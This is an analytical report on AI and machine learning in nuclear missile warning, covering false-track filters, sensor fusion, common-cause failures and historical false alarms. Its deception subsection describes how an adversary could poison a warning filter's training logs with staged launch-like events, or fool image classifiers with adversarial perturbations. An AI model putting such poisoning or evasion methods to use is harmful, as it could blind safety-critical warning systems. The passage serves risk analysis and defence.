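The strongest argument for machine learning here is that the fixed rules let through a very large number of false tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or five or six real events a month. A false alarm here is a track that an operator has to look at, not a warning that reaches the president.

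The Space Force therefore paid for a project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The software classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, including its motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. At the reported monthly rate, operators would face about 1,300 false tracks instead of nearly 6,500, which is still about 240 for each real event.

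The more real events the test included, the more reassuring it is that the filter missed none, but Sodders does not give that number. If the sample had the same mix as everyday operations, it contained only about 83 real events. A filter that missed none of 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. If the engineers included thousands of real events, the limit would be far lower.

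It is also unclear whether operators see the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders describes a system that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, that the software would flag a track that didn't look like a missile and still show it to the operator. Showing rejected tracks is safer, because a person can correct a wrong rejection, but it saves operators less work.

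The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that the SBIRS ground stations would start using it that year. The evidence indicates that the software was tested, but there has been no public confirmation that it entered use, and Agahi still described its benefits as conditional in November 2026.

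Stengel expected the problem to grow, since more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. That makes some kind of better filter hard to avoid. But the average figure does not separate easy cases from hard ones. An experienced operator would probably dismiss many of the tracks the software removes in seconds. False alarms are dangerous when they resemble a missile in speed, shape and altitude, and a filter that relies on those features is likely to keep them.

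### Published experiments

Far more research is available on the general problem of finding targets only a few pixels wide in infrared images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review of the field, dates the first papers specifically on this problem to 1994. By 2026 researchers were publishing three to five a week, and some had given different systems the same name.

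*FSGNet* (2026), a typical example, compares a new neural network with traditional methods and rival networks on three standard collections of images. In the sample images it presents, the networks gave far fewer false alarms than the traditional methods in most scenes, but several missed targets. In one scene, only FSGNet and a rival called UIUNet found every target. UIUNet produced many false alarms in other scenes, particularly when targets were faint, which reflects the trade-off in the table above. FSGNet did well throughout, but its designers chose the sample images, so they are weak evidence that it is the best of the networks. They are stronger evidence that networks in general handle clutter better than older methods.

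The way researchers count false alarms makes it hard to apply such results to missile warning. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a survey, defines the false-alarm rate as the number of wrongly marked pixels divided by all the pixels in the image, and reports it in millionths. At a rate of one in a million, the illustrative sensor would produce a false pixel every second, or 86,400 a day, about a thousand times as many as a plain 6-sigma threshold lets through. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because their test images contain real clutter and the threshold calculation includes only noise. Even so, a network with an excellent benchmark score could overwhelm a warning centre with false alarms unless later steps removed most of them. The survey also leaves to future work the development of models that perform well on any type of scene, which a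 warning satellite would need because it has to watch nearly every type.

The wildfire study is a closer match in some ways, because it concerns heat sources on the ground seen from orbit. It developed a network of less than one megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite, for uncalibrated images in a single infrared band. The network first learned what ordinary scenes look like from unlabeled images, and was then adjusted using known fires. Fire appears in very few of the pixels in such images, as missiles do in missile-warning images. The study scored its models on the full range of test data, not on the more balanced sample that researchers sometimes use to make this problem easier. The small networks performed competitively.

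Mistakes matter less in fire detection than in missile warning, though. A fire may burn for hours, so a satellite that misses it has another chance to detect it, but a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. A false fire report leads to a phone call or a wasted trip. Neither experiment used data from missile-warning satellites or tested a complete chain from image to launch report.

### Missiles that nobody has recorded

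Warning crews do see real launches, sometimes many at once. Ayre (2026), in *Seconds Matter*, describes a barrage of more than 150 missiles fired towards Israel in April 2024 and an Iranian attack that October in which a US crew tracked nearly 200. The April barrage alone involved more missiles than the number of real events in two years at the rate Sodders reported. Engineers working on regional missile warning therefore have a substantial and growing record of real launches to learn from.

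There is much less data on nuclear attack. Beaulieu and colleagues point out that short-range missiles burn cooler and for less time than intercontinental ones, so examples of one are an imperfect guide to the other. Countries test intercontinental missiles, but usually one at a time and from known sites. Radar engineers have a similar shortage of data. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska first tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile in June 2025 (Hair, 2025, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*).

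Simulation is the obvious way to fill the gap, but the DSP study shows its limits. Beaulieu and colleagues generated artificial observations and estimated the launch from them, assuming that the system had identified the missile correctly and that the stored profile was perfect. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare the other errors, but they acknowledged that the profile could be a major source of error in practice. If engineers trained a detector on simulations of this kind, the training data would include no missiles that departed from their profiles, and testing it on more of the same simulations would not expose the weakness. Artificial signals can also exercise real sensors. A runner-up in the competition that funded the false-track filter proposed a spacecraft carrying payloads that would stimulate the sensors.

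Even without machine learning, software can misidentify an unfamiliar missile. If it searches a library of missile profiles for the best match, it will always find one, however poor the fit. Unless it also checks the quality of the match, it will apply the wrong profile and may miscalculate the launch point and impact area. Early predictions of the missile's path are uncertain in any case because, as *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes, the missile can change course while its engines are burning.

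Stengel said engineers would add new weapons to the false-track filter's training scenarios as countries developed them. That works only once someone has observed the weapon or has good enough intelligence to simulate it, so it doesn't help with a missile that an enemy has kept hidden until a war. A simple brightness rule would probably still pass a large unfamiliar missile, but a filter that weighs dozens of features might reject it. Engineers could then struggle to work out why.

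### Deception

Concealing the launch of a large missile from an infrared satellite would be very difficult. The plume's signal is hundreds of thousands of times stronger than the noise, so an attacker who halved its brightness would gain almost nothing. Classification looks like a more promising target. An attacker might alter a missile's burn or trajectory so that its track resembled that of a space launch or a less threatening weapon. Faking an attack is also hard, because a fire on the ground could imitate a plume's brightness but not its climb and acceleration. An attacker could reproduce those with real rockets, but at considerable cost and risk.

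Decoys mainly affect the radars, because a missile releases them after its engines stop, when the satellites have already detected the launch. Radars then detect a group of objects, only some of which carry warheads. American researchers have worked on telling warheads from decoys since 1958, according to *Radars for Ballistic Missile Defense Research* (Ingwersen and Lemnios, 2000). Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help by combining data from several sensors. But the training examples would come largely from decoys that the United States had built or observed, and an enemy could design different ones.

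Researchers have also shown that someone who knows how an ordinary learned image classifier works can make it give a confident wrong answer by changing a picture in small, carefully chosen ways. It is not publicly known whether this would work against missile warning. The attacker would have to control how a pattern of heat looked through the atmosphere to a sensor 36,000 kilometres away, probably without access to the classified model.

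Data poisoning, or corrupting the data a system learns from, might be easier. Sodders writes that the designers of the false-track filter drew on logs from everyday operations. A foreign government can considerably influence what those logs record about its own territory. It could repeatedly stage harmless events that resembled the first seconds of a launch. If engineers labelled them all as false and retrained the software, the filter might learn to discount the pattern. There is no public evidence that any country has tried this. Human crews can also grow used to a repeated pattern, but a retrained filter would make the same mistake at every ground station that used it.

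## Combining sensor reports into a judgement of attack

A satellite report and a radar track of the same missile reach the warning centres minutes apart and in different forms. Sensor fusion combines these and any other reports into one estimate of what is happening. Fusion usually makes the estimate more accurate. It also makes people more confident in it, which is justified only if the sensors' errors are independent.

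### From separate reports to one track

The software first puts all the reports on a common time scale and corrects for known errors in timing and pointing. If a sensor's clock is one second wrong, a missile coasting at 7 kilometres a second will appear 7 kilometres out of place. The software then converts the satellite's lines of sight and the radar's distances into one set of coordinates.

The two kinds of sensor rarely detect a long-range missile at the same time. Its engines stop within about seven minutes of launch, and on Blair's timeline the ground radars detect it only after ten minutes or more. The software therefore has to project the satellite track forward to the point where the radar should detect the missile. An error of 20 metres a second in the estimated speed puts the predicted position off by 6 kilometres after five minutes.

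The next step, association, determines which reports concern the same object. Suppose the projected satellite track has a typical error of 4 kilometres and the radar measurement a typical error of 3. If the errors are independent, the two positions should typically differ by about 5 kilometres, the square root of 4² + 3². An echo 6 kilometres from the projection is a plausible match, and one 50 kilometres away is almost certainly something else. Matching is much harder in a large attack, because ten projections and ten radar tracks can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and several may fit about equally well if the missiles fly close together. Commanders will see a larger attack than there is if the software splits one missile into two tracks, or a smaller one if it merges two missiles.

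Once it has a match, the software updates the track by averaging the two positions, giving more weight to the more accurate one. In this example, the radar gets 64 per cent of the weight and the satellite projection 36 per cent, and the typical error falls to 2.4 kilometres. The software then projects the new track forward and repeats the process with the next measurement. The standard version of this method is called a Kalman filter.

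The figure of 2.4 kilometres is correct only if the errors are independent. If a shared clock fault pushed both positions in the same direction, the typical error of the average would be about 3.4 kilometres, larger than the radar's alone, but the software would still report 2.4.

The software also attaches a measure of confidence, which is easy to misread. It may calculate a missile's position to within 3 kilometres with no indication of whether the launch is an attack or a test. The track finally appears on a display as a single line on a map, and an operator cannot tell whether one sensor or five produced it unless the designers chose to show that.

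### From tracks to an assessment

In the United States, ITW/AA combines sensor reports for missile warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also uses data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and covers attacks on US allies and overseas assets as well as on North America. Saltini and colleagues write that its algorithms combine the raw feeds and automatically characterise possible threats. Public accounts do not explain what combination of tracks would lead a warning team to report medium or high confidence.

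People make the final assessment. NORAD provides the assessment for North America to both the US and Canadian governments, according to its commander's *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026). The assessment requires more than good tracks. Sensors might track one missile from a test range on an announced date and forty from a field of silos equally well, but only the forty would look like an attack.

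A missing report can be as hard to interpret as a false one. Guillot told senators that Russia's Sarmat missile is meant to be able to evade older warning radars by approaching from the south. Such an attack would produce an infrared report with no radar track to confirm it, and so would a satellite fault. Fusion software would therefore need to account for which radars could have detected the missile before treating the missing track as evidence of a false alarm.

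### What Pathfinder did

NORAD's Pathfinder is the best-documented use of machine learning to combine sensor data in North American defence. Before Pathfinder, staff had to search files from separate systems by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In September 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit hired Kinetica and Raven Black to build a prototype for about $3.5 million. The Air Force ordered a working version a year later, under a contract worth up to $100 million over five years.

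The prototype took in live radar feeds, the position signals that aircraft broadcast, civil flight plans and weather data. A single feed could produce 400 to 500 million records a day. Host reported in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that the system also used raw radar data, so it could find weak signals that older software ignored. It filtered out clouds and other clutter, linked the remaining records into tracks, classified the objects and alerted operators.

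The often-repeated figure of more than 300 sensors comes from Mike Brown, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, quoted in C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to* (2021). It is the number of sensors the system could draw on, not the number that confirmed any one track.

NORAD tested Pathfinder on recordings of past failures. In 2015 a man landed a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, in central Washington, and no single monitoring system recognised it. General Glen VanHerck, who then commanded NORAD, said Pathfinder detected it easily when given the data from that day. The prototype also raised alerts in other cases that the older systems had missed.

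These tests are good evidence that the old systems were wasting useful information, but weaker evidence that Pathfinder would work well in daily use, because the testers chose cases in which they knew there was something to find. The published accounts do not give a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the software would have flagged birds or weather on an ordinary day.

Claims about Pathfinder's speed are also hard to assess. Colonel Ross Morrell, who directed the project, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had no figures showing whether it made the work faster. A few months later, Brown said it had "cut minutes off" the roughly 12 minutes available for a decision about an attack over North American airspace. He may have had newer results, but C4ISRNET reported no measurements. VanHerck said that NORAD's regional sectors were already using the system in place of a process that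 had relied heavily on phone calls.

The original reports describe Pathfinder as an air-defence system, while Mishra and Reiner describe it as part of the early warning of incoming nuclear weapons. Kinetica planned to add space surveillance and classified sources, but none of these accounts shows Pathfinder processing data from missile-warning satellites. Pathfinder is still relevant to nuclear attack because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons.

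### Maven and other later systems

Later projects have similar aims, but none has been publicly confirmed to have replaced Pathfinder. In August 2024 Guillot said that US Northern Command, which he leads alongside NORAD, was moving to the Maven Smart System and should finish that autumn. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that he wanted to share live information, including data on targets and supplies, with other commands. He did not mention Maven in his 2026 statement on NORAD's warning duties.

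The Air Force has since asked for $39.2 million in the 2027 budget for experiments at the two commands. Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) quotes a budget document that describes plans for "AI driven dashboards and alerts" combining sensor feeds, supply data and mission plans. The document's examples are border monitoring, trafficking and general awareness of activity around North America. Forecast International's analyst compares the planned dashboards with Maven, but the quoted request does not mention Maven or missile warning.

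The evidence that STRATCOM uses Maven is indirect. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the military used it in "every combatant command, or regional theater". STRATCOM is a combatant command but not a regional one, so the description may not include it. Even if STRATCOM has Maven, it could be using the system only for conventional planning or intelligence.

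*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, gives a fuller account of the system's use in conventional war. At US Central Command, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and it can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models put boxes around possible targets, and other software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison does not measure how often the combined picture was wrong.

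The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request for threat-identification software comes closer to missile warning. The proposed system would combine radar and satellite data with live video and classified intelligence reports. Peck reports that its alerts should support an analyst who approves each step, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process. The system should also send results directly to other machines. The unit asked bidders to show improvements over existing systems, which may eventually produce better measurements than those available for Pathfinder.

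### What a second alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why confirmation matters so much in nuclear warning. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Suppose also that a satellite system and a radar system would each detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. In a hypothetical billion days, an attack would come on 1,000, and the satellites would raise the alarm on 990 of those. They would also raise it on about a million days without an attack. If the alarm sounds and nothing else is known, the chance of an attack is therefore 990 in roughly 1,001,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

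Now suppose both systems raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, they would both detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks and both raise a false alarm on about 1,000 days. The second alarm therefore raises the chance of an attack from a remote possibility to about 49 per cent.

But the systems might sometimes fail together. Suppose a tenth of each system's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other system. Those shared faults alone would produce 100,000 days with two false alarms, and the chance of an attack after two alarms would fall to about 1 per cent. The table shows how quickly the second alarm loses value as the shared fraction rises.

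| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of attack after two alarms | Average time between double false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2,700 years |
| 0.1% | 33% | 1,400 years |
| 1% | 8% | 250 years |
| 10% | 1% | 27 years |
| All | 0.1% | 2.7 years |

Each individual system is exactly as accurate in the bottom row as in the top row, so testing the systems separately would not reveal the difference.

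Real warning crews would also check whether the two reports agreed in time and place. If both alarms had to fall within the same ten-minute period, chance coincidences would be 144 times rarer, and two independent alarms would mean a 99 per cent chance of attack. The check would remove few of the false alarms caused by shared faults, because these tend to match. If a tenth of false alarms were shared, the chance of attack would still be about 1 per cent.

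The starting estimate matters too. If officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to about 50 per cent.

### How AI could remove the independence

Dual phenomenology, the use of sensors that rely on different physical principles, protects against faults in the sensors themselves but not against errors in the software that processes their measurements.

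A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. AI could introduce one most obviously if a single model filtered both the satellite and the radar data. Separate models could have the same problem if engineers trained them on the same material. Because no recordings of a nuclear attack exist, a team might use one simulator to generate both the heat and the radar signatures of enemy missiles. If the simulator misrepresented how a missile behaved, both models would learn the same mistake. The models could also share a faulty software library or receive a bad update on the same day.

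Shared errors also make missed attacks more likely. In the illustrative example, two independent systems would both miss one attack in 10,000. If a tenth of their misses had a common cause, they would both miss about one in 900.

The Pentagon has been moving towards common software in conventional operations. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Replacing several incompatible systems can remove delays and copying errors, but users can then no longer catch a mistake by noticing that two systems disagree.

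Reliance on one supplier creates a similar weakness. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on classified systems and would not let that happen again. Using models from several companies would help if one failed or withdrew, but the models would not be fully independent, because companies often train on overlapping data.

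These examples do not show that US missile warning has already lost its independence, but nuclear modernisation is under some pressure to follow them. A Federation of American Scientists (2026) paper says nuclear modernisation must align with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. A March 2026 memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026) gave the Maven platform stable funding as part of that effort. This suggests that nuclear programmes will face requests to use common tools. It is unknown whether satellite and radar processing will share a model.

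The Missile Defense Agency plans to improve its software for classifying objects, including at the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025). If several radars used the same classifier, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed. An infrared report would still be independent as long as the satellites used different software, so sharing a classifier only among radars would matter less than sharing it with the satellites too.

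### When an error arrives as a fact

A mistake can also pass from one AI model to the next without any record of how uncertain the first model was. Suppose an image-recognition model labels covered lorries in a satellite picture as mobile missile launchers, with 70 per cent confidence. A database stores the label but not the percentage. A language model then writes in a summary that launchers have left their base. Another program counts the database entry and the summary as two sources. An officer who reads the result sees a confirmed report, although it is based on one uncertain identification from a single picture.

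Counting the same evidence twice can greatly distort an estimate. If an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the launchers have moved, a report that is nine times as likely to appear if they have moved as if they have not raises the chance to 50 per cent. If software then treats a summary of that report as new evidence, the estimate rises to 90 per cent, even though the summary adds no information.

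The error could then affect how people interpret a missile warning. An officer who believes that launchers are moving may put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and a single false alarm would then make an attack seem as likely as not. Only the sensor that gave the false alarm would have to malfunction.

Parts of such a chain already exist in conventional systems. CSIS describes a demonstration by Palantir, Maven's main contractor, in which Maven took in detections from another company's AI and made them available to AI agents for analysis. A former technology chief of the programme said language models could look for patterns in thousands of such detections. Maven's designers have made it easy for people to check the original labels, but checking becomes less practical as detections increase, and the person who reads the final summary may not have checked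 them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that errors could spread in this way between AI systems outside the formal nuclear network. Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw the Pentagon's original Maven project, is particularly concerned that nuclear decision-makers may not know AI has shaped the information they receive. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. His warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and he says no existing simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a crisis. He also wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

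### Why fusion may still be safer

One reason to automate fusion is that a tired officer comparing several screens can match the wrong tracks or overlook a sensor that has stopped working. Pathfinder's tests suggest that separate systems can miss things that their combined data would reveal.

Fusion software can also look for disagreement between sensors. If a satellite reports a missile whose path should cross a radar's view, the software can calculate when the radar ought to detect it and alert the crew if nothing appears. Agahi argues that AI could identify malfunctioning sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. Technical faults caused some of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, so catching them could be valuable. In the illustrative calculation, software that caught nine out of ten shared faults without rejecting any real attack would raise the chance that a double alarm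 was genuine from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Crews would face double alarms about once every 250 years instead of every 27.

Software could also save crews time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. His figures describe targeting work and sound like a rough estimate. Still, if software did even part of the gathering in a warning centre, crews could spend longer calling sensor sites and questioning what they see.

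The argument is strongest for software that points out conflicts and leaves the original reports unchanged. It is weaker for software that resolves the conflicts itself, because a wrong answer presented with high confidence would hide the disagreement that could have alerted the crew.

### Keeping an independent path

Engineers can get many of the benefits of fusion without giving up independent confirmation. In the simplest design, the satellite and radar systems each report whether they have detected a missile before either receives the other's result. Fusion software then combines the reports on a separate display. If the combined picture shows an attack and one of the original systems does not, the crew can see the conflict.

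The designers would have to control how one sensor cues another. The system could still use a satellite report to point a radar, but the radar should keep its normal detection threshold, or at least record whether it would have detected the object without the cue.

Different software on each path would reduce the risk further. The radar path might keep its existing rules while the satellite path used a learned filter, or two teams could develop models with separate training data and simulators. Operators would also have to update the paths separately. If they ran new software on one path for some months before changing the other, a bad update would be less likely to affect both at once.

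To prevent double counting, every report could carry a permanent record of the sensor measurements behind it. Fusion software could then identify that a summary and the image it describes share a source, and count them once. The record would also need to preserve each model's uncertainty. Preserving uncertainty is harder for language-model summaries than for radar tracks, because one sentence may draw on dozens of reports of varying quality.

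ITW/AA already has one useful independent check because its operators speak directly to the sensor sites. A person at a radar station can report a power fault or a maintenance test that the data do not show. The call is a weaker check if both people are looking at the same fused display, so the site needs to keep its own view of the raw data.

Keeping two separate paths costs more money and is less efficient, because each path needs its own engineers and tests, and crews will have to deal with disagreements that a single system would have settled for them. The paths also would not be fully independent, even if the two teams worked apart. Neither team would have data from a real nuclear attack, and both might make the same wrong assumptions about what one would look like.

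## False alarms and the people who judge them

Automated systems have several times sent senior officers false warnings of missile attack, and each time people caught the mistake before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Declassified memoranda and two official reviews describe the American cases almost minute by minute, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely more on recollection. The evidence shows fairly well what the officers on duty relied on, and gives some idea of what a modern AI system would have done in the same position.

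### Test data on a live screen, 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and the computers automatically sent the warning to other command centres. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memorandum (attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*) that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live display.

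Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning had the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers doubted it because, within about a minute, staff at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, found that it contradicted the sensor data. The infrared satellites were working normally but showed nothing to match the launches on the display. The radars were also working and had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. By Brown's account, an emergency conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not on board.

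Several details remain in dispute. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that was testing NORAD's computers had "inexplicably" passed into the warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to rule out an attack. A later Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

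The best-known version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. He wrote that William Odom, a White House military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story second-hand from Brzezinski. The various totals may differ because they cover different types of missile or different moments.

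AI could easily have made this alarm worse. Engineers would have to train a classifier largely on simulated attacks, and the screens were showing a simulated attack. The classifier would probably have matched it closely to its training data and reported high confidence. A simple rule that flagged any attack warning unsupported by a working sensor would have done better. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but officials said there was no money. Its remedy afterwards was to move testing to a $16 million centre at another site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

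### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the resulting false alerts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

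At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memoranda to Carter. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern warning radars. A later display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

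Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts rejected the false data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. NORAD's own warning screen never showed the false data because its information arrived by another route. In November 1979, the false data had formed a coherent picture at several command posts, so only the lack of sensor detections had revealed the error.

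The response began before the judgement was complete. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because a procedure already under way required it. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

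Technicians then installed software to catch the fault, but on 6 June the error came back, the software missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The senators wrote that NORAD had reproduced the error by running its computers as they had been on 3 June. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive suggests that NORAD may have reproduced the error at first and then failed in later attempts.

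NORAD dealt with the cause of these alarms without AI, though a machine-learning monitor might have detected the strange numbers earlier. NORAD added a code to detect transmission errors, a screen that shows what it is sending, and checks that each outgoing message matches the data behind it. It also stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. Until a review of the system was finished, the command centres kept a secure telephone connection open so that officers could override a false computer warning by voice, according to a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980).

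Hart and Goldwater were less satisfied with what happened after the crews recognised the error. They described "an air of confusion" and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. He expected a real attack to be massive, and the ground radars showed no sign of one, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as launches. RFE/RL reported that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

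A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru gives a possible explanation for the failure. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle, through more of the atmosphere, which absorbed unwanted sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. Parts of this explanation are speculation, according to the analysis, but the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit as a backup the following year.

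The evidence doesn't show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he often gets credit for it. He was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the alert moved up the chain of command automatically. Accounts differ on whether he reported the alarm as false or decided not to report it.

His first reason for doubt, which was about strategy, was correct in this case but would have misled him if an enemy had opened with a few missiles aimed at leaders and command posts. The fact that radars detected no missiles was better evidence, but only once real missiles would have had time to come into view.

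A learned filter might have recognised the reflections if engineers had trained it on images from the same satellite at the same time of year. But if they had not foreseen the alignment, the training data could easily have lacked it, and the filter would have made the same mistake as the program. The filter also could not have replaced Petrov's argument that a real attack would be large. Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether they are a threat. Engineers could write Petrov's assumption into the software, but an enemy who discovered it could exploit it.

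### A rocket that Norway had announced, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a large scientific rocket off the coast of Norway, and it looked like the start of a US nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had given notice of the launch, but it had not reached the people who needed it.

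The sensors worked in this case, but the radar crew lacked a document. The rocket was real, so a second sensor of a different type (dual phenomenology) would have confirmed it rather than resolved the alarm, and better filtering would not have helped either.

Of the four alarms, AI could help most with this one. A language model can search notices written in several languages and formats, and other software can compare the announced time, place and direction with the radar track. The system would have to be connected to wherever the notice had arrived, and the lack of such a connection may have been the original problem. It should also show the notice beside the track and keep the track on the screen, because an attacker could announce a research launch as cover.

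### What crews are used to

Serious alarms were rare even in 1979 and 1980, though minor ones were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,622 "missile display conferences" in 1979, the first and lowest level of consultation between US command posts. Of these, 78 concerned possible threats to North America and the rest were routine. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,228 such conferences, or about 12 a day. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior officers and was convened four times in those 18 months. GAO counts a fifth, on 6 June, but Brown's memorandum mentions only a lower-level conference that day. No one had ever convened the highest level, a missile attack conference, which would include the president.

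Crews therefore had constant practice at dismissing false reports, and every serious alarm they met was false. This encourages scepticism, and Brown saw a risk that crews would miss a real attack. The machine-learning filter that the Space Force paid for would remove four-fifths of the false tracks operators see. Operators would have more time for each remaining track but much less practice at rejecting false ones, and they might trust the remaining tracks too much.

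The good outcomes are also weaker evidence for human judgement than they look. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, arguing that officials might have been more likely to launch bombers, or worse, if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The sample is also small. If each alarm were an independent trial, four successes out of four would still allow a failure rate of about one in two at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. The true rate is probably far lower, because several people would have had to make the same mistake in turn, but four cases are too few to establish that.

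### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also affected the results, as did whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

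The participants were members of the public, so any effect may be larger or smaller in trained warning crews. The pattern is still relevant, because a short introductory course on AI could bring officers to the level at which people trust it too much. Commanders should also be careful how they present a new tool, because a crew told that it removes 80 per cent of false tracks may trust it more than a crew that has also seen examples of its mistakes.

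Trained officers do not always defer to a machine. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the US West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules technically required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start a conference call that included Brzezinski and Brown. Odom (1979) recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the officer and his colleagues considered the call but did not start it. The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

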